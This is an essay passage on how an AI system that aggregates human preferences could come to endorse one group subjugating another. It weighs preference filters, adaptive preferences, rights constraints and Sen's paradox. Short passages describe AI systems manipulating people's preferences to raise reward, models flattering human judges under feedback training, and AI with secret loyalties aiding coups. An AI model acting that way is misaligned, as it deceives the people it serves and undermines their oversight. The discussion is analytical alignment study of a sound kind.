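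Behaviour alone may not show whether someone harms another person out of spite or to punish a wrong. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experiments in which people make others worse off even when they also lose by it, and attributes this to spite, envy or malice. It distinguishes this from altruistic punishment, in which someone punishes a person for breaking a social norm. Experimenters can separate the two in laboratory games by controlling what each player has done before. Outside the laboratory, if a member of B burns A's crops and loses a day's wages doing it, a system would have to know whether he believes that A has wronged him, and perhaps also whether he is right.

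### Justifying the filter

Any filter on people's preferences departs from taking them as they are. Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that technologies should respond to human values and needs, "whatever they are", and giving hostile preferences zero weight makes an exception to this. *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a forum post about Russell's three principles, describes them as incomplete because preferences do not by themselves deal with evil. It adds that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots eventually added a fourth rule to their original three.

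Goodin tries to justify filters by appealing to preferences that people already have. Some people wish they did not have certain desires, so a system that ignored those desires would be doing what they want. People might also agree to set aside their meddlesome preferences if everyone else did the same. This second argument works best among equals, because if A can rule B and has nothing to fear from B, A gains little from such an agreement.

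Goodin finds a reason to ignore a sadist's hostile demands in the sadist's own desires. He argues that the sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity. Goodin infers that the sadist must implicitly want public policy to respect human dignity, even if he demands the opposite. This argument doesn't apply to someone who wants only a worker's labour. Goodin concedes that designers may ultimately need ideals that do not come from people's preferences.

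People also filter their own preferences when they decide things together. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often voted differently on public works than they had said they would, because discussion made the good of the community more important to them. An AI system that learned from people's private choices would miss this kind of change.

Another approach, taken by Harsanyi and Dworkin, justifies the filter by the reasons for adding up preferences in the first place. Dworkin said that including external preferences is a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out is undercounting, because it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" begs the question, since a preference counts twice only if we have already decided that it should count once. He also denies that a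 utilitarian contradicts herself by counting the preferences of people who hold rival theories. She can think they are wrong and still count what they want, although she then has to carry out policies that make no sense by her own standards.

Harsanyi's exclusion also fits badly with his argument from the observer who could be anyone in society. She might turn out to be a member of A and enjoy ruling B, so she has a reason to want that enjoyment counted. Filtering the scores lowers her expected utility from Rule in the strong case from 6.4 to (0.6 × 7.5) + (0.4 × 1) = 4.9, and she no longer prefers Rule to Equality. Chang instead imagines an observer committed to equal concern and respect for everybody. That observer has a reason to disregard A's enjoyment, but only because Chang has built a moral principle into the description.

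A filter can also reject something that everyone wants. Suppose two feuding neighbours would each lose 1 point if both their gardens were destroyed, but each would gain 2 points from seeing the other's loss. Both prefer destruction, but the system protects the gardens because the filter removes their spite and leaves only the losses. Chang shows that a theory of fairness can avoid this conflict by letting unanimous preferences override it. The filter would then apply only when somebody stood to lose from the hostile preference and objected.

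This compromise would still let the filter protect B, whose members object to Rule. But a designer who justifies the filter by equal concern for A and B will have trouble explaining why the system may subjugate B for cheap labour but not for A's pleasure.

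## When subjugated people come to prefer their position

Most of the protections for B described so far work only while its members object to Rule. In the mild case, suppose they get used to Rule after living under it for some years, and their score for it rises from 1 to 5. Equality still totals 600, but Rule now totals (60 × 7) + (40 × 5) = 620. A system that adds up scores therefore switches to Rule and records an improvement, even though A still decides where B's members live and work, and they still cannot vote or leave.

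At a score of 5, B's members still prefer Equality, but the sum is already higher under Rule, as it is whenever their score is above 4.5. If their score rises above 6, they prefer Rule, and other safeguards fail too. Maximin selects Rule because the lowest score is now higher there. In a bargain measured from Equality, B's members no longer use their veto. A's claim to rule B for B's own good also passes the check suggested earlier, because B's members are now better off by their own standards.

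### How preferences adapt

In the fable of the fox and the grapes, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster (2016) uses the fable to question utilitarian theory in *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983. A utilitarian would conclude that the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he expects not to get them, so it is hard to use his opinion to justify keeping them from him.

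Elster uses the term "adaptive preference" only for preferences that change unconsciously, in response to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, as *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, adds that he excludes changes that come from learning, from deliberately shaping one's own character, or from manipulation by someone else. Under Elster's test, necessity has not shaped a person's desire to do something if they are free both to do it and not to do it. B's members cannot pass this test under Rule, because they are not free to leave. If they were free to leave and stayed, we would have more reason to trust their contentment, but A would no longer be subjugating them.

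Nussbaum thinks Elster condemns too much. Children who want to fly like birds drop the idea, and most short adults give up hope of becoming basketball stars. These changes work in the same way as the fox's, and people are usually better off for them. Elster is more concerned with cases such as feudalism, under which people did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum argues that to separate these cases from the short adult's, Elster needs a theory of what people have a right to expect.

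Amartya Sen focuses on people who lack basic goods and do not complain. Nussbaum describes his example of a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In the survey, 45.6 per cent of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. Sen concludes that a utilitarian sum gives authority to such distorted perceptions.

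Nussbaum notes that privileged people can adapt too, and may feel unusually discontented when they lose the people who used to look after them. This makes subjugation harder to reverse. In the mild case, suppose B's score for Rule rises only to 3, but A's members get so used to ruling that their score for Equality falls from 6 to 5. Both outcomes then total 540, and any further adaptation by either group gives Rule the higher total.

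Sen's cases include people who, through lifelong habit, never had the desire at all. Nussbaum met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They did not consider themselves malnourished, and apparently felt no anger about their situation. After a government programme to raise their awareness, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They had become much more discontented, so a system that tracked only their satisfaction could have counted the programme as a failure, at least at first.

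Rulers can also produce adaptation on purpose. John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* that men wanted women to be willing slaves, not merely obedient ones, and so educated girls to believe that the ideal female character was submissive.

### The objection from respect

Anyone who calls a preference adaptive risks insulting the person who holds it. Nussbaum reports that critics ask what right feminists have to tell women what is good for them, and accuse feminists of brainwashing women who already had their own ideas. The worry is greater with a powerful AI system. If it is allowed to disregard any preference it judges adaptive, it can overrule people who have thought carefully about their lives and simply disagree with its designers.

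Nussbaum replies that we can respect people without treating all their desires alike. People criticise and rank their own desires, and a theory that ignores this treats them more like infants than adults. Tradition and intimidation can also weaken people's wish for basic liberties, so a system that simply defers to their present wishes may serve democracy badly. She adds that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the improvements afterwards and would not have chosen to go back.

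Some people who seem to have adapted their preferences may not have changed them. Someone who stays in a bad situation may be making the best of the options she knows about, and would choose differently if she had others. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people often attributed adaptive attitudes to her but tended to see them as rational and free. The survey cannot settle whether those attitudes are rational and free, but it shows that calling an attitude adaptive need not imply that it is irrational.

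The difference matters for a system that learns from behaviour. If B's members stop protesting because A punishes protest, their score for Rule is still 1, even though they may behave as if it were 5. Asking them safely about options they don't currently have could reveal the true score without overruling anyone. But this won't help if the score really has changed.

### When the AI system causes the change

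An AI system may cause people to adapt, because people who are easier to satisfy give it a higher score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, analyses this possibility mathematically. The paper starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which a fixed reward function *R* scores every step. It then makes the reward function depend on θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions.

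At step *t*, the world is in state *sₜ*, the person is in cognitive state *θₜ*, and the system takes action *aₜ*. A transition function gives the probability of each next pair, *sₜ₊₁* and *θₜ₊₁*, so an action can change the person as well as the world. The system maximises the expected total of the reward *R*θ(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*) over all steps. The designers must decide which θ to use to calculate the reward.

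In one example, a system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob originally wants never to see them, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer, he would always want to see them. No plan is best by both his original and his later preferences, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics may not show which to use. A different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, such as one in which a reluctant pupil comes to love reading because a teacher insisted on it.

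One option is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that moment. The first exposure then scores −100 and each later one 100, so turning Bob into a believer gives a positive total from the third step. Recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. Scored the same way, imposing Rule in the mild case loses 140 points in the first period, before B adapts, and gains 20 in every later one. Imposing it therefore gives the higher total if the system plans for at least nine periods. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a simple class of cases with one possible, irreversible change of preferences. If the change makes a higher long-run average reward possible, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause it.

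Scoring everything by people's final preferences is even more permissive, because their earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge answers after reading them. A model can therefore do well by persuading or flattering its judges.

Using people's initial preferences can block changes that we would welcome, even though it seems safer. If a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Using initial preferences also doesn't always prevent a system from influencing people. Suppose Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes.

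Carroll and colleagues consider five other objectives:

- The system can use the preferences people would have developed without it. It then gives up on helping them improve on that development, and it can still push Derek into poetry.
- It can follow current preferences but leave their development exactly as it would have been without the system. In most of the paper's examples, this leaves it with nothing to do.
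- It can look only one step ahead. This rules out long campaigns of persuasion, but clickbait raises engagement immediately and does its damage later.
- It can act only if none of the preferences a person might come to have would rate the result below inaction. This allows influence that all of them welcome, but in Bob's case it allows only inaction.
- It can use one set of preferences that the designers have chosen as correct. Carroll and colleagues put CEV in this category. Everything then depends on the designers' choice, and Derek's case shows that the system may still move people away from the chosen preferences.

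Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe the changing combined preferences of a group. The table applies this idea to the mild case, assuming that B adapts fully after one period under Rule and that inaction leaves the society as it is.

| Preferences used for scoring | Society starts at Equality | Society starts under Rule, with B already adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Current, planning nine or more periods ahead | Rule | Rule |
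| Final | Rule | Rule |
| Initial | Equality | Rule |
| Those people would have without the system | Equality | Rule |
| Current, with no influence on preferences allowed | Equality | Rule |
| Current, looking one period ahead | Equality | Rule |
| All possible preferences, each with a veto over changes | Equality | Rule |
| B's preferences from before it adapted, chosen by the designers | Equality | Equality |

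Several of these objectives prevent the system from imposing Rule, but only the last one ends it. The others keep B under Rule because they count B's adapted preferences or rule out changing them.

### Measurements of AI influence

Recent experiments show that conversations with AI can change what people prefer, although none tests whether people come to accept being ruled. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The effect also appeared among people who had initially preferred a human.

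Immediate answers might reflect only the latest experience, so Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people were to talk to ChatGPT every day. Preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. Some of the shift may be ordinary learning, since participants in the short experiments found the AI more supportive than they had expected. But the shift could still leave people more dependent on AI, so we can't judge it by its size alone.

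A system can also shift people's priorities without trying to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The others first read a fixed AI-generated text. Those who talked to a model then gave personal goals more priority relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task.

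The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with chatbots. When a chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and it was 6.81 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though only 26 people contributed to this result. Ratings did not change significantly after neutral conversations.

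The participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that they did not notice the influence, but this is indirect evidence. The persuasive chatbot also pushed high ratings down and low ones up, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the sample was small and young.

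The direction of a model's influence can depend on the principles its designers give it. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who interacted with a model programmed with duty-based principles showed a duty-based inclination 0.77 standard deviations stronger than a control group's. A utilitarian model strengthened people's utilitarian inclination by 0.67 standard deviations. Designers who measure people's preferences after they have used such a model may therefore be partly measuring the effects of their own choices.

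### What people would want if informed and free

The main remedy is to replace people's present preferences with those they would have under better conditions. Harsanyi's "true" preferences are one version, and CEV is a more ambitious one. Better information can change preferences a great deal. The women in Andhra Pradesh did not know they were malnourished, and learning this alone could change what they wanted. If B's members score Rule at 5 because they falsely believe that everyone lives this way, learning the truth might bring their score back to 1. The total for Rule would then fall to 460, and the system would choose Equality.

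Information is not always enough to correct preferences formed under subjugation. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who worked at a brick kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work. Jayamma did not protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. Another woman, Vasanti, stayed for years with a violent husband because she was afraid that she could not survive without him. Neither woman seems to have been in what Harsanyi called the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". But Nussbaum argues that to exclude their states of mind, we would have to require freedom from fear and traditional hierarchy, and a sense of one's own worth. These requirements already express a view about how people should live together.

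The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to avoid such judgements with a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person reflects repeatedly on the available facts without evaluative language, pressure from prestigious people, or rewards and punishments. Brandt considered a desire rational if it would survive this process or result from it. He expected the process to remove desires such as an aversion to marrying someone of another race, because such aversions come from culture rather than experience. Nussbaum answers that people may also learn their aversion to cruelty and their passion for justice from their culture, so a procedure that removed everything learned this way would remove too much.

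Nussbaum makes a similar point about videos shown by SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women. Women who watch others like themselves doing new kinds of work gain the confidence to try it. Other videos could teach them to stay at home or put up with abuse. She argues that we regard only the first change as progress because we already value self-respect and economic independence.

Designers of CEV would face the same choice. CEV appeals to the people we wish we were, which could make matters worse for someone raised as Mill described, since she may wish she were more submissive. CEV also assumes that people have thought for longer, which might lead her to reject that ideal, but the result would then depend on how the designers combined the two conditions.

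In the running case, designers could imagine B's members fully informed but still living under Rule, or fully informed after years of freedom. If the score is 5 in the first version and 1 in the second, the choice of version decides between Rule and Equality. One reason to prefer the second is Mill's claim that people who have tried both liberty and its absence prefer liberty. The claim is partly factual, and designers could check it by asking such people. But designers would still have to decide whose experience counts, since A's members may also have tried both arrangements and prefer to rule.

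Even a perfect correction of B's preferences only returns the sum to its original scores, and in the strong case these already favour Rule.

Nussbaum also argues, following Sen, that a person's inability to get enough food matters in itself, not only because it leaves her dissatisfied. If someone engineered a population to be content with very little, its members would still lack what they need. On this view, designers need a standard for how people live that does not depend on what those people want or would want after reflection.

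## Rights, minimum guarantees and consent as outside limits

Designers can build such a standard into an AI system as a limit that people's preferences cannot override. The system first removes every option that breaks the limit, then uses preferences to choose among the rest. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes this as constrained maximisation, which means finding the policy with the highest utility among those that satisfy a set of norms. If *L* is the set of options that break no limit, and *V*(*x*) is the value that the aggregation rule gives to option *x*, the instruction is:

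choose the *x* in *L* with the highest *V*(*x*)

*Bounded Morality* (2026) gives an equivalent formula in which permitted options keep their usual value and all others get minus infinity. A limit against subjugation leaves Equality in *L* and removes Rule, so the system chooses Equality in both cases, however much A would gain from Rule. The limit can also save computation, because the system doesn't have to evaluate the removed options. But as the system's plans grow, it has to check the limit for more people and over longer periods.

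Limits of this kind work in simple simulations. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) tested agents on simulated rescue tasks in which the norm was to avoid hazards. Agents with this norm built in as a constraint never broke it, whereas an agent that pursued only its assigned task and one that pursued only utility both did. When crossing a hazard used up time or resources, an agent with the constraint completed 81.3 per cent of its assigned tasks, compared with 72.6 per cent for the task-only agent. A limit therefore need not make a system less useful. However, subjugation is much harder to define than a simulated hazard, which programmers can specify exactly.

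### Limits and large weights

Designers could instead protect B by giving its interests a very large weight. In the strong case, Equality has the higher sum only if B's weight is above 1.2. With a weight of 10, Rule has the higher sum only if each member of A gains more than 33.3 points. This protects B much better, but a large enough gain to A still outweighs B's loss. If 1,000 people rule over one woman who loses five points, a gain of just over 0.05 points each is enough at the same weight.

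The weight also distorts decisions unrelated to subjugation. For example, the system would take nine points from a member of A to give one point to a member of B. A fixed penalty for subjugation would avoid this. If designers knew the largest gain that Rule could bring, they could set the penalty above it, and the system would make the same choice as under a limit. But they are unlikely to know the largest possible gain for a powerful AI.

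*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) describes another problem with building the protection into a system's values. Future technology might create beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do, and a system that maximised well-being might replace us with them. Designers could train the system to believe that any group of humans is worth more than any number of these beings. If this belief is false, a capable system may find evidence against it and drop it. If the system keeps the belief, it may draw bad conclusions from it, such as that human DNA is what makes humans valuable. It might then replace people with a huge number of creatures that have human DNA and feel nothing. A system with a limit against replacing people can believe that the replacement would be better and still not carry it out.

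Barrington's main argument for absolute limits applies even if the forbidden act is not always wrong. Suppose designers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that subjugating B is right and a 1 in 20 chance that a fault will make the system recommend it wrongly. If the system recommends Rule, the chance that it is right is 0.001/0.051, or about 2 per cent. Even a committed utilitarian could therefore want a limit that stops the system from acting on this recommendation.

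### Force, harm and human rights

The term "side constraint" comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick held that people's rights limit what others may do to them, even if breaking the limit once would prevent several similar violations. He left open whether a catastrophe could justify an exception. The rights he describes protect people against force, theft and fraud but do not entitle them to help. An AI that respected these rights would have to determine who owns what, who is using or threatening force, and what people have agreed to.

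These constraints would stop A from imposing Rule by force. They might not stop A from buying all the land and offering food only to those who sign away their freedom. Nozick thought a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery, so his constraints alone cannot prevent subjugation.

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), allows society to coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good is not a sufficient reason, so one person can't justify coercing another by claiming that the other needs guidance. An AI that applied the principle would have to detect coercion and harm, and determine which losses count as harm. Mill did not think every loss justified interference. For example, someone who wins a competitive examination disappoints the other candidates, but he thought society shouldn't stop her from competing.

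Mill argued that people are not free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. But he also exempted children and peoples he considered uncivilised from the harm principle, and allowed despotism over those peoples if it aimed at their improvement. Many colonial rulers justified their rule in the same way. If the AI kept this exemption, A could describe B as unready for freedom.

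Human rights law offers a more specific list. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966, bans slavery and servitude even in a national emergency. It also protects the right to leave any country and the right to vote. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as a condition in which someone exercises powers of ownership over a person. This definition does not mention the person's feelings, so an AI could apply it by examining who controls B's work and movements and what happens to those who disobey.

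The law is less strict about some of the things that B loses under Rule. Governments may restrict movement for reasons such as public order. The Covenant guarantees the vote only to citizens, so A might try to strip B's members of their citizenship. The treaty also binds states, not machines, so designers would have to decide which of a state's duties an AI should have, and whether it should follow courts when they disagree.

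### A minimum for every person

A minimum guarantee removes any option that leaves someone below a certain level. Suppose that level is 4. When B's members score Rule at 1, the guarantee excludes it in both cases. In the mild case, once they have adapted and score it at 5, the guarantee allows it. The system then chooses Rule by 620 to 600, although B's members still cannot vote, leave or choose their work.

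The guarantee can even give the system an incentive to change what B's members want. In the strong case, Rule has the higher total but breaks the guarantee. If the system could persuade B's members to score Rule at 4, Rule would meet the guarantee and its total would rise to (60 × 10) + (40 × 4) = 760. Designers therefore have to define the minimum by something other than reported satisfaction.

A minimum guarantee can instead be stated in terms of capabilities, which are the things a person is really able to do and be. Nussbaum proposes a threshold for each of ten central capabilities, including being able to move freely, take part in political choices and seek work on an equal basis with others. The rule fails this test whatever B's members think of it.

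| How designers state the minimum | B newly under Rule, with a score of 1 | B after adapting, with a score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A reported score of at least 4 | Excludes Rule | Allows Rule |
| A score of at least 4 by the preferences B had before Rule | Excludes Rule | Excludes Rule, but people born under Rule have no earlier preferences |
| The ability to vote, leave and choose one's work | Excludes Rule | Excludes Rule |

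Nussbaum would guarantee people an ability without requiring them to use it. People who can vote may stay at home, and members of B who trust A's advice may follow it. This is her answer to the objection that the guarantee overrides members of B who have come to like their position. Those members lose only an arrangement in which they and their neighbours have no choice.

Capabilities are harder to observe than reports of satisfaction. A woman who has never tried to leave her country looks much the same whether or not she would be allowed to. The AI would have to find out what would happen if she tried, for example from the law and how people who did try were treated. Some capabilities also cost more than a society can afford. If someone has an illness that nobody can treat, requiring a minimum level of health would rule out every option, so the guarantee has to allow for what is possible.

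### Consent and boundaries

A consent rule forbids the system from doing certain things to a person unless she agrees. If everyone could veto everything, an AI that serves billions of people would be allowed to do almost nothing. A narrower rule would give each person a veto only over the use of her own body, home and labour. B's members could then refuse to live under Rule but could not stop A from painting its houses a colour they dislike.

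The system would have to detect whether someone agreed, understood what she was agreeing to and could have refused. If A controlled their food, B's members might understand and agree but be unable to refuse. They might also agree because they had adapted to their situation. Designers could require that anyone who consents be able to withdraw later. This would exclude Rule even if everyone in B accepted it at first, because Rule leaves them no way out.

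Critch, who with Russell studied how one AI can serve several principals, tries to define the protected area more objectively in a series of posts from 2022. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he divides the world into a living system's interior (*V*), its perceptions (*P*), its actions (*X*) and its environment (*E*). The perceptions and actions together form its boundary. Ideally, the environment affects the interior only through perceptions, and the interior affects the environment only through actions. Critch measures inward leaks, which he calls infiltration, by adding up or otherwise combining this quantity over time:

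*I*(*Vₜ₊₁*, *Xₜ₊₁*; *Eₜ* | *Vₜ*, *Xₜ*, *Pₜ*)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The formula measures how much the environment reveals about a person's next thoughts and actions once we know her present thoughts, actions and perceptions. If the amount is zero, there is no leak. An implant that changed her thoughts without her perceiving anything would cause a leak. A similar formula measures outward leaks, such as those caused by a device that reads thoughts she has not expressed.

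Critch would allow some boundary crossings. If two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, and each does so through its own decision process, the exchange violates neither boundary. He compares this with the principle of respect for people's autonomy in the Belmont Report, a US statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects. He also speculates that groups of living systems tend to develop shared rules about boundaries, because others can check a boundary more easily than a private preference. If so, people who disagree about most things might still agree on boundaries as a limit.

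However, measuring infiltration does not detect subjugation by threats. Suppose A tells B's members that it will shoot anyone who leaves. They believe the threat and stay. The threat reaches them through their perceptions, and they choose their actions themselves, so measured infiltration can remain at zero. Designers could draw a larger boundary around B's land and institutions, since Critch's examples of boundaries include fences and national borders. They would then have to decide which boundaries deserve protection, and A might claim that B lives inside A's boundary.

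### Unused power and seizures of power

All the limits so far concern what someone does to people or what condition people are in. Pettit's standard, which he set out in *Republicanism* (1997), is freedom from domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. An AI applying this standard would therefore have to detect unused power, for example by examining laws, weapons and how people can resist or appeal.

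This standard also applies to the AI's own objective. Suppose the system follows majority votes and maintains Equality because ten members of A vote for Rule and the other 50 vote against it. B's members are safe for now, but Rule would win by 51 votes to 49 if 41 of those 50 changed their minds. B is in the position of a slave with a kind master. The same is true, to a lesser extent, under any objective that makes B's freedom depend on what A happens to want. To end this dependence, designers need a limit that A cannot remove.

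Nobody could abolish all unused power. Police officers and parents have some, and an AI strong enough to enforce limits on everyone would have a great deal. Pettit argues that power does not dominate people if they share control over it through elections, courts and ways of contesting decisions. People would therefore need effective ways to challenge and correct the AI, because even a benevolent AI would break the limit if nobody could correct it.

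A narrower limit would forbid an AI to help anyone seize unchecked power. People who attempt coups have usually needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, a small group might not need anyone else's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends that developers and governments establish rules against AI systems assisting with coups. It also recommends that they check AI systems for secret loyalties to particular people, since a system with such a loyalty would ignore the rules if those people attempted a coup.

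The system would have to recognise a seizure of power from small parts of it, because someone planning a coup may ask one copy of the system to write drone software, another to draft an emergency order and a third to list the homes of judges. The ban also must not cover ordinary politics, in which parties legitimately seek power, so the system should check whether a plan would remove the courts, elections or other means by which people could reverse it.

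Such a ban would stop a general who tried to make himself ruler of both groups. It would not clearly stop A from voting for Rule by 60 to 40 under existing law, unless designers defined "unchecked power" to include a majority's power over a minority that cannot vote or leave. The ban therefore works best alongside limits that protect B's members directly.

### When a right conflicts with what everyone prefers

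A designer might want an AI to respect rights and also to grant any wish that everyone shares. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no procedure can guarantee both for all possible preferences, even if the rights are very small. He required only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of outcomes, such as sleeping on one's back or one's belly.

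Amartya Sen's best-known illustration involves two men, often called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude can read the book, Lewd can read it, or nobody can. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good, and would rather read it himself than have it go unread.

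| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The conflict follows in four steps:

1. Prude has the final say over whether he reads the book or nobody does. He prefers that nobody does, so "nobody" must rank above "Prude".
2. Lewd has the final say over whether he reads it or nobody does. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd" must rank above "nobody".
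3. Both men prefer that Prude reads it than that Lewd does, so "Prude" must rank above "Lewd".
4. "Prude" is now above "Lewd", "Lewd" is above "nobody", and "nobody" is above "Prude". Whichever outcome the AI picks, another one ranks above it.

An AI required to respect both men's rights and their shared preference would have no permissible choice. A guarantee against subjugation can clearly conflict with a unanimous wish for subjugation. Sen's example is more surprising because neither man wants to give up control over his own reading. The conflict arises because each also has preferences about what the other reads.

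Some defenders of liberalism reject this way of describing rights. An essay on Econlib treats the example as an attempt to undermine classical liberalism. Nozick argued that rights do not rank outcomes. People exercise their rights first, which settles some facts about the world, and society then chooses among the remaining outcomes. Lewd reads the book and Prude does not, even if both would have preferred something else. Treating rights as an outside limit in this way resolves the conflict by giving up the guarantee that unanimous preferences will be satisfied.

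Another reply is that rights holders can waive their rights. Prude could agree to read the book on condition that Lewd does not, and both would prefer the result. This seems reasonable for a novel, although someone would have to check that Prude read it. Allowing waivers is more dangerous in the case of subjugation, because a right that B's members can sign away will not protect them if A has pressured them or they have adapted to their subjugation.

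Designers could also ignore each man's preferences about the other's reading, as Dworkin's filter would. That would leave only Prude's wish to avoid the book and Lewd's wish to read it, so the conflict would disappear. Other changes to the theory have not removed the conflict. Mapping Ignorance reports a result by the philosopher Hun Chung that it can return even if the theory allows people to describe and understand the same events differently.

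The problem also affects freedom from domination. Christian List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004) that this freedom, as Pettit conceives it, is formally very similar to Sen's minimal rights, and so conflicts with unanimous preferences in a similar way. Sen's conflict arises only for some patterns of preference, so it is avoided if those patterns never occur. List thinks the conflict with Pettit's freedom can't easily be avoided this way. This is plausible, because that freedom is meant to protect people whatever others happen to prefer.

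An AI that must both respect rights and satisfy preferences needs an order of priority. If rights come first, people will sometimes miss an outcome they would all have preferred. For example, a limit against subjugation would forbid the coin toss between rule by A and rule by B, which everyone preferred to Equality when each ruler scored 12. Anyone who thinks the loser should not have to accept the result of the toss for life will think the limit is justified despite this.

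### Small risks

Almost any action carries some risk of contributing to a serious wrong. A new road might help an army to invade, and even doing nothing might allow a coup. If subjugation has a value of minus infinity, any action with some chance of leading to it has an expected value of minus infinity. A system that considered every risk would therefore rate all its options equally bad. If it considered only violations that were sure to happen, it could risk people's freedom whenever the outcome was uncertain.

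Barrington's solution gives each action two scores. The first is its expected deontic weight, which measures how far the action is likely to uphold or violate the system's duties. The second is its ordinary expected value. The system rounds the first score to the nearest multiple of some number *n* and picks the action with the best rounded score. It uses expected value only to break ties.

Suppose that subjugating one person has a weight of −1 and that *n* is 0.01. An irrigation project with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the subjugation of B's 40 members has an expected weight of −0.00004, which rounds to zero, so the system may build the project if its benefits are large enough. The lottery that Nash bargaining selected in the strong case, with a 12 per cent chance of Rule, has an expected weight of −4.8, so the system would reject it in favour of Equality.

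Another approach ignores all probabilities below some threshold. Barrington objects that this would treat a tiny risk of killing one person the same as an equally tiny risk of killing a billion. Rounding the expected weight instead preserves the difference between them. Rounding also gives better results when every option carries a serious risk. If one option is very slightly riskier than another but cures billions of headaches, both will usually round to the same number, so the system can choose the cure.

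Choosing *n* is difficult when the number of people varies greatly. An action with a one-in-a-trillion chance of subjugating 8 billion people has an expected weight of −0.008, which rounds to −0.01. The system would reject it if any safer option rounded to zero, even one with hardly any benefits. Raising *n* to 1 would allow the action, but it would also allow a one-in-a-hundred chance of subjugating all 40 members of B. Barrington lets *n* depend on the context, so someone still has to make the important decision of how to set it.

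Small risks can also add up. If *n* is 0.01, the system could accept a one-in-ten-thousand risk to B, because the risk's expected weight is only −0.004. After a thousand such decisions, the chance of subjugation would be about 9.5 per cent. Barrington suggests rounding more finely when the system has already taken risks. If many copies of an AI acted separately, they would need to share a record of the risks they had taken. Otherwise, each copy could use the full allowance.

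Barrington's own example shows a stranger consequence. Ronnie points a revolver at Amber with a bullet in exactly one of its 100 chambers. He has an absolute duty not to kill but no absolute duty to save lives. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, and not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If the bullet is in any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only frighten her.

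Suppose we treat a 1 per cent risk of killing as zero. Ronnie should then pull the trigger if enough other lives are at stake. But if he knew where the bullet was, he should not pull the trigger, wherever it was. He would certainly kill Amber if the bullet was in the first chamber, and he would frighten her for nothing if it was elsewhere. Together, these verdicts violate the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you should do something whether or not a fact is true, you should also do it when you don't know whether the fact is true.

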